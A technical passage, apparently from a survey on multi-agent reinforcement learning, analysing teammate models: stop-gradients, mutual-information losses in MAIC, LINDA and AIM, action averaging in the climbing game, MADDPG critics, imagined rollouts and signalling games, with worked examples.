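A teammate model is rarely trained separately from the rest of the agent. The model and the agent's action-value function usually share a network that summarises the local history, and the model's latent vector feeds into the action values or into messages. Backpropagation can therefore let errors in the value estimates change the teammate model, and let prediction errors change the layers that the action values depend on. A *stop-gradient* blocks either path by passing numbers forward unchanged but sending no gradient back.

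Letting reward gradients update the teammate model makes sense when the model outputs a latent vector that the policy takes as an input. The vector can then encode whatever details about the teammate help the team earn reward, including some that the prediction labels don't cover. Yuan and colleagues train this way, using the value error to update every parameter.

When the output is a probability, however, training can distort it to compensate for an error elsewhere. Suppose the first agent in the load example overestimates the reward for lifting together as 2 instead of 1. With the correct prediction of 0.3, it values lifting at $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, while its real average is −0.05. Training can close the gap by correcting the reward estimate or by lowering the predicted probability to 0.18, which gives the right value from a wrong prediction. A stop-gradient on the prediction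 prevents the second change, so training has to correct the reward estimate.

Gradients from the teammate-prediction loss can train the shared network to retain information about teammates that it would otherwise discard, but they can also add noise to its representations. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids this noise by placing a stop-gradient between its teammate predictor and the encoder, because teammates' actions are partly random while they are exploring and still poorly trained.

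*Wiring Matters* (2026) measured the damage such a gradient can do in single robots that follow spoken-style instructions, rather than in teams. The robots' network had an extra output for affordances, the ways in which an object can be handled. Average success was 93.1 per cent without this output, 96.2 per cent when a stop-gradient isolated it, and 85.5 per cent when its gradient reached the main network. With the gradient unblocked, the robots still handled objects as well as before but were worse at working out what an instruction referred to. A team's history network has no pretrained grasp of language to lose, so the effect may not be the same size in teams.

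Prediction gradients need the most caution early in training. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) blocks the gradient through one of two terms in its objective because its model of the other agents' actions is inaccurate at first and that term is more sensitive to the errors. A reasonable starting point is to block prediction gradients until the model clearly beats a simple baseline, then test whether allowing them raises the team's reward.

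### The mutual-information loss

In Multi-Agent Incentive Communication (MAIC), Yuan and colleagues train the teammate model to increase the mutual information between the latent vector and the teammate's action, using a loss that doesn't involve predicting the action. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated and positive otherwise.

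The encoder takes $h_i$ and $d_j$ and outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the latent vector $z_{ij}$. Together these define a normal distribution $p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, d_j)$, from which the agent draws $z_{ij}$. During training, a second network takes the same history and identity, plus the teammate's action $a_j$, and outputs another distribution over the latent vector, $q(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, d_j)$. This is the variational distribution, a learned approximation of a distribution that is too hard to compute.

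Yuan and colleagues then give a lower bound, a quantity that the mutual information can never be less than:

$$I(z_{ij}; a_j \mid h_i, d_j) \;\geq\; -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, d_j)\,\|\,q(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, d_j)\big)\right].$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. To raise the bound, training minimises the divergence, added up over all pairs of agents:

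$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, d_j)\,\|\,q(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, d_j)\big)\right].$$

*Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss in AIM, a method for teams that do not communicate.

### Why the loss does not require an informative latent vector

The right-hand side of the bound is the negative of a non-negative quantity, so it is at most zero, while the left-hand side is at least zero. The inequality therefore holds for any pair of networks, including untrained ones, and raising the bound to its maximum of zero guarantees nothing about the mutual information.

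A bound with this weakness can still be a useful training objective. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (2019) trains messages with a bound that is also never positive, because it equals the negative of a cross-entropy. That cross-entropy falls only when a network better predicts the receiver's action from the receiver's history and incoming messages, so minimising it favours messages that improve the prediction.

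The MAIC loss does not require the encoder's output to carry information about the teammate. The network $q$ receives all of the encoder's inputs, so it can reproduce the encoder's distribution exactly without using the action. The divergence is then zero whether the encoder outputs a detailed summary of the teammate or the same vector every time.

To see how training reaches that result, suppose the latent vector has a single entry and both networks have a spread of 1, so the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. After a certain history, the teammate lifts three times in ten and otherwise waits. The encoder's mean is 0, while $q$ has a mean of 1 if the teammate lifted and 0 if it waited. The average loss is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, all of it because $q$'s mean depends on the action.

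Training removes this loss by drawing the three means together. If it adjusts all three with the same step size, their sum stays constant, so they meet at one third. They would meet there even if the teammate lifted nine times in ten. Before they meet, the encoder's mean depends on how often the teammate lifts, so the loss may pass on a little information early in training, but in this example none of it remains once the means are equal.

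The conditioning on the local history creates a deeper problem. Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *LINDA*, an earlier method from an overlapping team, derive the same kind of loss with the teammate's whole history in place of its action. Written for the action, their derivation starts from an exact identity:

$$I(z_{ij}; a_j \mid h_i, d_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, d_j)}{p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, d_j)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, d_j)\,\|\,q(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, d_j)\big)\right].$$

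The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. Cao and colleagues then note that the encoder reads only the agent's own history, so given that history, the latent vector is independent of what the teammate has seen and done, and $p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, d_j) = p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, d_j)$. Substituting this turns the remaining term into minus the KL divergence, which gives the bound printed in the paper.

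The same substitution turns the dropped term into the same divergence with a positive sign, so the two cancel. The mutual information is therefore exactly zero for every encoder, and the objective has nothing to maximise. This is because the vector is computed from the agent's history and random noise, so it adds no information about the teammate's action once that history is known. The derivation in *ROMA* takes the same step for agents' roles.

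MAIC differs in that its agents communicate. The latent vector shapes a message that can change the teammate's action, so the vector and the action may be dependent when the agents act. But this dependence measures how much random noise in the sender's latent vector influences the receiver, not how well the sender predicts the receiver's action. It also disappears if the algorithm samples a new latent vector when it replays a stored step, because the new sample cannot have influenced the old action.

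*DCMAC* (Huo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) justifies a similar bound by noting that the latent variable and the action are not independent, but the bound would hold even if they were. Another loss does more to shape the teammate model. It trains a network that reads only a short message to match the latent vector that another network computes from the teammate's own history. A constant vector would also satisfy this loss, but the target vector is also used to compute action values, so reward gradients encourage it to vary.

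These conclusions follow from the losses as published, assuming the networks are flexible enough to match each other. If $q$ did not receive the local history as input, it could no longer copy the encoder, and the encoder could reduce the loss by predicting which action would follow. A constant latent vector would still bring the loss to zero, so the objective would need another term to rule that out.

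### What can still make the latent vector informative

The experiments suggest that the loss has some effect. When Cao and colleagues removed it from LINDA on three SMAC maps, the team won less often, and giving plain QMIX a network of similar size did not make up the difference. In AIM, Wu and colleagues found that removing any one of their losses lowered performance, though removing this one lowered it less than removing either of two others. Yuan and colleagues removed the whole teammate model rather than the loss alone, so their ablation cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the encoder. Setting the weight of the loss to zero in the public code, LAMDA-RL's *MAIC*, would test the loss alone.

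The loss could help without adding information about teammates. It penalises an encoder whose output changes in ways that $q$ has not yet learned to match, which may make the latent vectors smoother and easier for the rest of the network to use. Cao and colleagues plotted the vectors from one SMAC battle and found that they formed clusters matching groups of units on the battlefield with the loss, but looked almost random without it. This suggests that the loss gives the vectors some structure, but units that are close together also see similar things, so the clusters do not show that the vectors predict what any unit will do.

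In MAIC, the information more likely comes from reward gradients. The error in the joint action value flows back through the mixing network, the teammate's action values and the message to the encoder. This trains the encoder to distinguish two situations if doing so leads to better messages. But the encoder may not learn to predict the teammate's actions. It could learn when a certain message increases the reward without representing what the teammate would have done without the message, and it learns nothing where messages don't affect the reward.

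AIM also directly discourages a constant latent vector. Its agents feed the latent vector, along with an estimate of what the teammate has been seeing, into a network that predicts the teammate's action. Wu and colleagues train that network with cross-entropy on the true actions, so a constant latent vector does worse than an informative one unless the estimate alone supplies everything the predictor needs. A decoder that reads only the latent vector and the teammate's identity would remove that exception.

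Cross-entropy on true actions also achieves what the mutual-information loss set out to do. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the standard lower bound for two agents' actions, which adds the entropy of one action, a measure of its uncertainty, to the average log-probability of a prediction of it. Applied to a latent vector, it reads

$$I(z_{ij}; a_j \mid d_j) \;\geq\; H(a_j \mid d_j) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}},$$

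where the decoder sees only $z_{ij}$ and $d_j$. The local history no longer appears in the condition, so the mutual information can be positive, and so can the bound. If a teammate's overall action frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. A decoder with a cross-entropy of 0.50 then shows that the latent vector carries at least 0.30 units of information about the action. For a given set of recorded play the entropy is fixed, so training the encoder and decoder with ordinary cross-entropy raises this bound directly.

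### Checks to run during training

The entropy in that bound is also the loss of the simplest baseline, which predicts each teammate's actions only from how often that teammate takes them. A teammate model should beat this baseline on episodes it has not trained on. The designer should hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and a random split would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set. The episodes should also be recent, since the teammates' policies change during training. Where agents move around a map, predicting that each teammate will repeat its last visible move gives a stronger baseline. The designer should record accuracy as well as cross-entropy, but a model that only matches the baseline's accuracy can still be more useful if it identifies when the less common actions are likely.

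A teammate model's average performance can hide the fact that it works only at close range, and two results suggest that visibility matters. In a foraging test by Yuan and colleagues, agents could see two squares in each direction. The latent vectors that teammates formed of the same agent differed most for the agent they rarely saw. On a SMAC map with two units, Cao and colleagues compared one unit's representation of the other with the other unit's representation of itself. The gap between the two peaked at the same moments as the spread of the first unit's latent distribution for the other. They suggest that the other unit was probably out of view at those moments, and that later methods could use the spread as a measure of confidence.

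A teammate model can be checked by grouping its held-out predictions by distance to the teammate, or by the number of steps since the teammate was last in view. If the model is working well, its cross-entropy rises with distance and levels off at about that of the frequency predictor. If it rises well above that level, the model is overconfident about teammates that are out of view. A loss that is equally high at all distances suggests that the encoder is not using the local history. A loss that is equally low at all distances may mean that the team repeats a fixed routine, which the model can memorise by step number. Randomising the starting positions, as SMACv2 does, would show whether this is happening.

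The latent vector can also *collapse*, meaning the encoder outputs almost the same distribution for every history. AIM's steadiness loss is lower when latent vectors at consecutive steps point in similar directions. A constant vector minimises both this loss and the mutual-information loss, so neither would reveal a collapse. A designer can check for one by comparing the variance of the encoder's means across histories with the variance of the noise added when sampling a vector. If the means have a variance of 0.01 and the noise has a variance of 1, the sampled vectors have almost the same distribution whatever the agent has seen.

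To test whether the latent vector is informative, which variation alone does not prove, one can freeze the encoder and train a small decoder to predict the teammate's action from the vector and the teammate's identity. If the decoder does no better than the frequency predictor, the vector gives it little usable information about the next action. If swapping latent vectors between histories barely changes the agent's messages and action values, the agent does not rely on those vectors.

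Some collapse is harmless. Cao and colleagues saw a dead unit's latent vectors shrink into a small region because the game fills its observations with zeros, so tests for collapse should cover only living units. If the vectors of living units also collapse, the designer can lower the weight of the losses that a constant vector satisfies, or add a cross-entropy loss on the true actions if the method lacks one.

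## Using predictions in value estimates

A prediction about a teammate changes what an agent does only if it alters the agent's action values. Designers can do this in three main ways. The agent can average the joint action value over the actions it expects from its teammate. The training algorithm can use predicted actions to compute the target used to train a value estimate. The agent can also feed a latent vector about the teammate into the network that computes its action values. These methods differ in how much a wrong prediction harms performance and in how much the agent must compute when it acts.

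### Averaging over predicted actions

Claus and Boutilier's agents took the probabilities in their average from a tally of past moves. A learned teammate model can supply new ones after every observation. With a single teammate $j$, the agent rates its action $a_i$ as

$$\bar{Q}(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \hat{p}(a_j \mid h_i, d_j)\, Q(h_i, a_i, a_j),$$

and takes the action with the highest rating.

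The climbing game shows how sensitive this average can be. Claus and Boutilier introduced it in 1998, and *QSIM* (2026) still uses it as a test. Two agents simultaneously choose A, B or C, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B | Teammate plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

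Suppose the teammate plays A with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between B and C. The agent's averages are then

$$\bar{Q}(A) = 26p - 15, \qquad \bar{Q}(B) = 6.5 - 36.5p, \qquad \bar{Q}(C) = 2.5 - 2.5p.$$

B is best when $p$ is below 0.118, C is best between 0.118 and 0.614, and A is best above 0.614. The agent should therefore try for the reward of 11 only when it is more than 61 per cent sure that its teammate will do the same.

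A modest prediction error near one of these thresholds changes the agent's choice. If the true probability is 0.55 and the model outputs 0.65, the agent expects 1.9 from A and 0.9 from C, so it plays A. A actually earns −0.7 on average, while C would have earned 1.1. The KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities is only 0.02, so the model is good by most standards. An error near the lower threshold loses even more reward. If the true probability is 0.2 and the model outputs 0.1, the agent plays B and earns −0.8 on average, when C would have earned 2.0.

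The probabilities of the less likely actions also matter. If the teammate plays C whenever it doesn't play A, A is the agent's best choice once $p$ passes 0.31, but if the teammate plays B whenever it doesn't play A, $p$ must pass 0.73. A model that correctly predicts the most likely action can therefore lead the agent to the wrong choice.

#### When an accurate prediction keeps the team stuck

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good outcome. While the teammate still plays at random, action A earns an average reward of −6.3, B earns −5.7 and C earns 1.7, so the agents start by playing C. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, one agent then found that B earned 6 against a teammate playing C. The other agent followed it to B, which raised the reward to 7, and they stayed there. Each agent correctly predicted that the other would play B, and B is the best reply to B. If only one agent had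 switched to A, the reward would have dropped from 7 to −30.

To leave this trap, an agent has to consider what its teammate could do as well as what it is likely to do. One of Claus and Boutilier's remedies mixes the average with the best reward that each action could bring if the teammate matched it:

$$C(a_i) = w \max_{a_j} Q(a_i, a_j) + (1 - w)\, \bar{Q}(a_i).$$

With $w = 0.5$ and the even split above, the agent would start choosing A at a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.61. Claus and Boutilier tested the mixture in a related game with two equally good outcomes, and it always led to one of them in the long run. Agents that used the maximum alone did poorly because they ignored which of the two outcomes their teammate was aiming for.

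Later methods have reached the best outcome in the climbing game. *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (2019) describes how an agent's model of its partner led it to choose A, which improved the partner's model and policy until both played A. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), a learner with an optimistic update earned 275 in the repeated game, while the other methods earned 150 to 175. Over 25 rounds, the length Papoudakis and colleagues used in their benchmark, 275 corresponds to 11 in every round and 175 to 7. Such optimism suits agents that train together but is riskier with an unfamiliar partner, who may never learn to play A.

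#### The cost of the average

The number of terms in the average grows quickly with the team. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, avoid most of this work by building the joint action value from terms for single agents and terms for pairs. If the agent predicts each teammate's action separately, the average becomes

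$$\bar{Q}(a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{a_j} \hat{p}(a_j)\, Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j) + \text{terms that do not depend on } a_i.$$

The last group cannot affect the choice, so the agent needs only 400 products to compare all ten of its actions.

Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) trains one agent to work with teammates that it doesn't control and that may come and go. In most tasks across three environments, GPL achieved significantly higher returns than every alternative tested, including versions that gave the network the predicted action probabilities as extra inputs instead of using them to average over teammates' possible actions. The result favours explicit averaging, though in these tests the learner could see the full state and the teammates' policies were fixed.

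Separate predictions also treat the teammates' choices as independent. Suppose two teammates both lift half the time and both wait the other half. A model that separately gives each of them a 0.5 chance of lifting implies a 0.5 chance that exactly one of them lifts, which never happens. Claus and Boutilier noted that their own formula has this weakness, which matters because agents that learn together often develop correlated habits.

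#### What an ordinary action value already contains

An agent can learn to act without any of this machinery, and its ordinary action values will still reflect its teammates' behaviour. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent's own action value is the average of the joint one over everything the agent doesn't know:

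$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \right].$$

After training, this value is already an average over teammate actions, weighted by how likely each action is after each local history. A teammate model given the same history can only reproduce that average.

The explicit average can still help while the team is learning. If the teammate in the climbing game begins to play A 70 per cent of the time, an agent that knows the joint values only has to update its prediction of the teammate's action. An agent with ordinary action values has to relearn the value of each action by trying it, and it keeps avoiding A as long as its old estimates for A stay low. Joint values also show which agent's action earned a reward. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), the longer account of GPL, gives this as one of its main reasons for learning them.

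Double-counting becomes an error when a designer adds the average to an ordinary action value instead of replacing that value with the average. In the load example, suppose the ordinary network has learned only the overall value of lifting, −0.05. In one particular situation, the teammate model correctly predicts a 0.35 chance that the teammate will lift, which makes lifting worth 0.025. The two values add up to −0.025, so the agent waits when it should lift. The sum counts the teammate's overall frequency of lifting twice, once in the old value and again in the prediction. Methods that add messages to action values can make the same error unless training adjusts both parts together.

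### Predicted actions in a critic's target

Many methods train two networks for each agent: the *actor*, which is the policy, and the *critic*, which estimates action values. The critic is used to train the actor, so it can take inputs that the actor will not have after training. In 2017, Lowe and colleagues introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which gives every agent a critic that receives all the agents' actions as input. They reasoned that when the critic receives these actions, an agent's environment no longer appears to change with its teammates' policies.

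The critic learns by matching a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next joint action:

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\left(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_n'\right), \qquad a_k' = \mu_k'(o_k').$$

Here $\mathbf{x}'$ is the information available at the next step, such as all the agents' observations, and $\mu_k'$ is a slowly updated copy of agent $k$'s policy. Computing the next actions this way requires access to every teammate's policy. To remove that requirement, Lowe and colleagues had agent $i$ learn an approximation $\hat{\mu}_i^j$ of each teammate $j$'s policy by minimising

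$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \hat{\mu}_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat{\mu}_i^j)\right].$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second, in which $H$ is entropy, mildly discourages overconfidence; the experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.001. The approximate policies then replace the true ones in the target:

$$\hat{y} = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\left(\mathbf{x}', \hat{\mu}_i'^{1}(o_1'), \dots, \mu_i'(o_i'), \dots, \hat{\mu}_i'^{n}(o_n')\right).$$

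The critic uses predictions only for the next step. For the current step, it uses the actions the agents actually took, because those actions produced the reward $r_i$.

Lowe and colleagues tested the approximations in a game where a speaker knows which of three landmarks a listener must reach. When the critics' target values used the other agents' true policies, the listener reached the correct landmark 84 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when each critic used only its own agent's data. Learned models of those policies gave the same success rate and did not noticeably slow training, even though the speaker's model of the listener still had a fairly large KL divergence from the listener's true policy.

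In the climbing game, by contrast, a divergence of 0.02 was enough to change an agent's choice. A likely explanation is that a prediction error affects the target only to the extent that the teammate's action affects the value. If the first agent in the load example is going to wait at the next step, the reward is 0 whatever its teammate does, so any prediction gives the right target. If the agent is going to lift, predicting a 0.4 chance instead of the true 0.3 raises the estimated value by 0.15. The error also reaches the actor only indirectly, through a critic that averages over many samples. One success in a two-agent game does not show that rough predictions are good enough when mistakes have serious consequences.

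#### How much a critic can help the actor

This approach adds no computation when the agents act, because they no longer need the critic or the approximate policies. The trained agent therefore has no prediction to use when choosing an action, and its actor receives only its own observations.

Lyu and colleagues show that an actor gets the same expected update from a joint critic, which knows the joint action, as from an individual critic, which knows only the agent's own history and action, provided both are accurate. This is because the update from the joint critic averages over what the teammates did. In the climbing game with a teammate that plays at random, an individual critic rates A at −6.3. A joint critic rates it at 11, −30 or 0, depending on the teammate's action, and these ratings also average −6.3. The joint critic therefore gives the agent no more reason to try A, and it adds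 noise with a standard deviation of about 17.

The theorem assumes that the critics have finished learning. During training, an individual critic has to track an average that shifts whenever a teammate changes its policy, while a joint critic can keep what it has learned about each combination of actions. This may be why Lowe and colleagues saw such a large gain. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between types of critic on most of the common benchmarks they tried, and individual critics did better on tasks that favour stable policies.

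#### A 2026 extension of MADDPG

Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, gave the actor some information about its teammates as well. Their network compares an agent's current observation with its previous one and guesses every agent's last action, although their abstract describes a mechanism for predicting other agents' intended actions. The guess becomes an extra input to the actor. They trained this network beforehand on random play and then froze it, so its outputs don't drift while the policies are learning.

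Their other change is to sample recent experience from the replay buffer more often. They call this importance sampling, though the term usually refers to reweighting samples to correct for uneven sampling. Once the buffer holds its full 750,000 steps, their setting draws about half the samples from the latest 69,000. Recent steps better reflect the teammates' current policies, so sampling them more often should reduce the effect of nonstationarity.

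They tested both changes in a predator-prey game, training a team of predators against prey with a fixed policy. They describe one training run each for plain MADDPG, MADDPG with action inference and MADDPG with recency sampling. Action inference led from early on, and recency sampling later caught up and may have overtaken it. Plain MADDPG was generally lowest. They did not test the two changes together.

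Single runs cannot show whether these differences would recur. Walden and colleagues argue that the differences are real because the ranking by highest episode reward so far stayed the same, and they say equally good methods would keep changing places. But each method's highest reward can only rise, and new highs become rarer as a run goes on. If three methods' rewards came from the same distribution, the method leading halfway through would still lead at the end two-thirds of the time.

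The source of the gain is also unclear. Plain MADDPG's actor receives only the current observation, while the inference network also receives the previous one. The improvement might come from this extra observation rather than from modelling teammates. Giving the plain actor both observations would test this.

### A latent vector in the agent's own action values

An agent can pass a latent vector about its teammates to the network that computes its action values, instead of predicting an action and averaging over it. AIM (Wu et al., November 2025) takes this approach. Its agents send no messages. Each one models how a teammate perceives the situation, what it believes and how it will act, an idea borrowed from active inference, a theory of how brains make decisions.

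**Perception.** The agent estimates what its teammate can see by shifting its own observation to the teammate's position. If the teammate is three squares to the agent's right and an enemy is five, the enemy is two squares to the teammate's right. The agent keeps only what falls within both fields of view, because it has no observations of the rest of the teammate's view. A recurrent network then combines these reconstructions into an estimated history for that teammate, $\hat{h}_{ij}$.

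**Belief.** An encoder maps the agent's local history and the teammate's identity to a latent vector $z_{ij}$. Its training losses include the mutual-information loss and a loss that keeps the vector steady from one step to the next.

A third network predicts the teammate's action from the estimated history and the latent vector. Its errors train the perception and belief networks. The agent doesn't use the predicted action when it acts, because Wu and colleagues consider single actions too hard to predict from a partial view. They expect the latent vector to reduce the effect of a mistake at any one step. The climbing game's narrow thresholds somewhat support that choice.

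#### Choosing which teammates to consider

Two filters decide how much each teammate's latent vector counts. The accuracy filter gives every estimated history a score $c_{ij}$, which is meant to measure how well agent $i$ has reconstructed what teammate $j$ sees. The agent keeps a fixed number of teammates with the highest scores. The relevance filter then compares the agent's own history with each remaining estimated history and produces attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which add up to 1. The agent forms the weighted sum

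$$e_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, z_{ij},$$

joins it to its own history, and computes its action values from the two together. A QMIX mixing network combines the agents' values during training.

The training losses do little to make the accuracy scores reflect accuracy. One loss makes $c_{ij}$ similar to $c_{ji}$, because both agents reconstruct the same overlap between their views. The other raises $c_{ii}$, the score an agent gives its own true history. Scores that put all the weight on the agent itself and none on its teammates would minimise both losses, so neither loss trains the scores to rank the teammates. Wu and colleagues rely instead on neural networks tending to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which should give a higher score to a reconstruction that resembles a true history. A direct alternative would train the score on the difference between the reconstruction and the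 teammate's recorded observation, which is available during centralised training.

#### AIM compared with other methods

Wu and colleagues compared AIM with several methods that don't use messages, including QMIX and QPLEX, and with two that do, MAIC and T2MAC (which sends messages to selected teammates). They ran each test with five random seeds. AIM had the best results in most cases on six SMAC maps. It beat both message-based methods on three hard maps that call for a clear division of labour, and matched or beat them on six SMACv2 tasks. It also outperformed a version of Yu and colleagues' sub-goal method in which every teammate was learning.

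Wu and colleagues explain the SMAC result by the units' starting positions. Units that start close together see much the same things, so messages add little information. This explanation fits SMACv2 less well, because units start further apart there and AIM still kept up with the message-based methods. Those methods may not have learned to use messages well in such varied battles. The results do not show that inference can replace communication in general. When a teammate knows something that the agent cannot infer from its own history, as in the load example, only a message can supply it.

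The table shows exact win rates, in per cent, from a further test on four SMAC maps. The middle column is for a version of AIM that computes the latent vector from the reconstructed view of the teammate instead of the agent's own history.

| Map | AIM, agent's own view | AIM, teammate's view | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 94.0 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| 3M_vs_2z5m | 93.3 | 84.4 | 32.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 58.7 | 50.4 | 0 |
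| 6h_vs_8z | 67.6 | 53.6 | 0 |

The gap between QMIX and AIM is very large on the last three maps, but AIM also has more networks and training losses, and the table does not include a QMIX agent of similar size. The comparison between the two versions of AIM is more specific. Using the agent's own history adds 5 to 14 percentage points, presumably because the reconstructed view leaves out whatever lies outside the overlap. Wu and colleagues also removed the latent vector, the action prediction and the filters one at a time. Each removal reduced performance, so the gain does not come from any one of them alone.

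#### What the latent vector adds

The latent vector and the estimated histories are computed from the agent's own local history, which the action-value network already receives, so in principle a large enough QMIX agent could compute the same values without them. AIM's extra losses help by training the agent to infer facts about its teammates that it might take much longer to learn from the reward alone.

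This also partly gets around QMIX's monotonic condition, which stops the mixing network from reversing the agent's preference between lifting and waiting. If the agent's history shows that the teammate is about to lift, the latent vector can help the agent's own network assign a higher value to lifting than to waiting before mixing. This helps only to the extent that the teammate's action is predictable.

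Unlike a critic, AIM's teammate model has to run whenever the agent acts, except for the action predictor, which can be dropped after training. At every step, an agent in a team of five maintains four estimated histories besides its own, computes a latent vector for each teammate, and applies both filters. But AIM doesn't sum over joint actions, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of teammates.

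### Imagined teammates

A latent vector can also influence values through imagined experience. An agent with a world model can generate a *rollout*, a sequence of imagined steps, and train its policy and value estimates on those steps. In a team, the steps depend on what the teammates would do.

*Dreaming Of Others*, published in May 2026, proposes giving its separate teammate vector to both the policy and the value estimate during a rollout. By sampling different vectors, the agent could practise with a range of imagined partners. When it later met a real partner, it would infer the vector from the partner's behaviour and adapt without further training. The intended partners include humans, whose policies and observations a training algorithm cannot access.

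The paper has not yet tested any of these proposals. It describes planned experiments in simple navigation tasks, in a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, and in Melting Pot, a collection of social games. Such experiments could check whether the environment vector and the teammate vector hold separate information. The environment vector has to reconstruct everything the agent observes, which often includes the teammate's position and movement. Nothing in the proposed loss prevents it from storing information about the teammate as well. The value estimate could then rely on that copy instead of the teammate vector, in which case sampling new teammate vectors would not produce different partners.

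*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests a similar design. Each agent imagines its future alone, and a teammate predictor supplies action probabilities at every imagined step. The actor and the critic both take these probabilities as input. The actor also uses them in the real environment, so the predictor has to run there too.

With training limited to 50,000 real steps, removing the predictor cut the win rate from 83 to 65 per cent on a SMAC map with three units, and from 65 and 74 per cent to zero on two maps with more units. In a cooperative version of Pong, removing it raised the score slightly, from 54.5 to 56.3. The paper suggests that following the ball matters more in Pong than knowing what the other player does.

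The falls to zero are due more to this design than to the maps, since plain QMIX, which has no teammate predictor, won 60 and 40 per cent of battles on those two maps with the same amount of experience. An agent that trains in a private imagined world gets all its information about what its teammates will do there from the predictor, so it depends on the predictor far more than a QMIX agent would.

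Errors also build up over a rollout. If a model predicts a teammate's action correctly 90 per cent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it gets the first five steps all right in 59 per cent of rollouts and the first 16 all right in 19 per cent. Shorter rollouts contain fewer errors but give the agent less to learn from.

When the training algorithm controls the whole team, it can avoid predicting teammates. In *MA-JEPA* (2026), every agent chooses its imagined actions with its actual policy, and a joint predictor predicts the next five steps. When the agents act, they use neither that predictor nor any other model of their teammates. *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), suggests the same division. Only one of the eight centralised methods it lists explicitly accounts for other agents' behaviour, compared with four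 of the five decentralised ones. A teammate model in imagined rollouts is therefore most useful when the agent must learn to work with a partner whose policy it cannot run, which is the case *Dreaming Of Others* is meant for.

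## Writing messages to steer a particular teammate

An agent that uses its teammate model only to choose its own actions has to take the teammate's behaviour as given. In the load example, the team then earns an average reward of at most 0.3, but it earns 1 if a message persuades the teammate to lift every time. To write such a message, the agent has to predict how the teammate will react to it.

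### Choosing the message the receiver will understand

The simplest setting for this problem is a *signalling game*. A sender observes a state $s$ and sends a message $m$. The receiver sees only the message and takes an action $a$, and both agents earn a reward $R(s, a)$ that doesn't depend on the message. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) studies agents that each learn such games from their own experience, without centralised training.

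Their sender learns an ordinary messaging policy $p(m \mid s)$ from the reward. Before it sends anything, it simulates how a receiver that knew this policy would interpret each message. By Bayes' rule, that receiver would give state $s$ the probability

$$p(s \mid m) = \frac{p(m \mid s)\, p(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(m \mid s')\, p(s')}.$$

The sender then picks the message that gives the true state the highest probability.

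Suppose a load is free half the time and stuck the other half. The sender can see which it is and can flash a green or a red light. The table shows the sender's current messaging policy and the simulation results.

| True state | Chance of flashing green | Chance of flashing red | Receiver's belief in the true state after green | Receiver's belief in the true state after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
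| **Free** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Stuck** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the sender always used its most probable message, it would flash green in both states and the receiver would learn nothing. The simulation leads it to flash green when the load is free and red when it is stuck. Suppose the two states are equally likely, lifting earns 1 with a free load and −0.5 with a stuck one, and waiting earns 0. A receiver that always sees green does best by lifting every time, which earns 0.25 on average. With distinct signals, it can lift only when the load is free and earn 0.5 on average.

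With two states and two messages, this rule separates the states whenever the messaging policy's message probabilities differ even slightly between them, because if green is more likely when the load is free, red must be more likely when it is stuck.

#### Why a model of the actual receiver did worse

Bhatt and Buro also turned the climbing game into a signalling game. The environment picks the row at random and shows it only to the sender, and the receiver picks the column. When both agents used ordinary Q-learning, in many runs the sender sent the same message for rows B and C, and the receiver responded by playing column C. This earns 6 in row B, where the best column earns 7.

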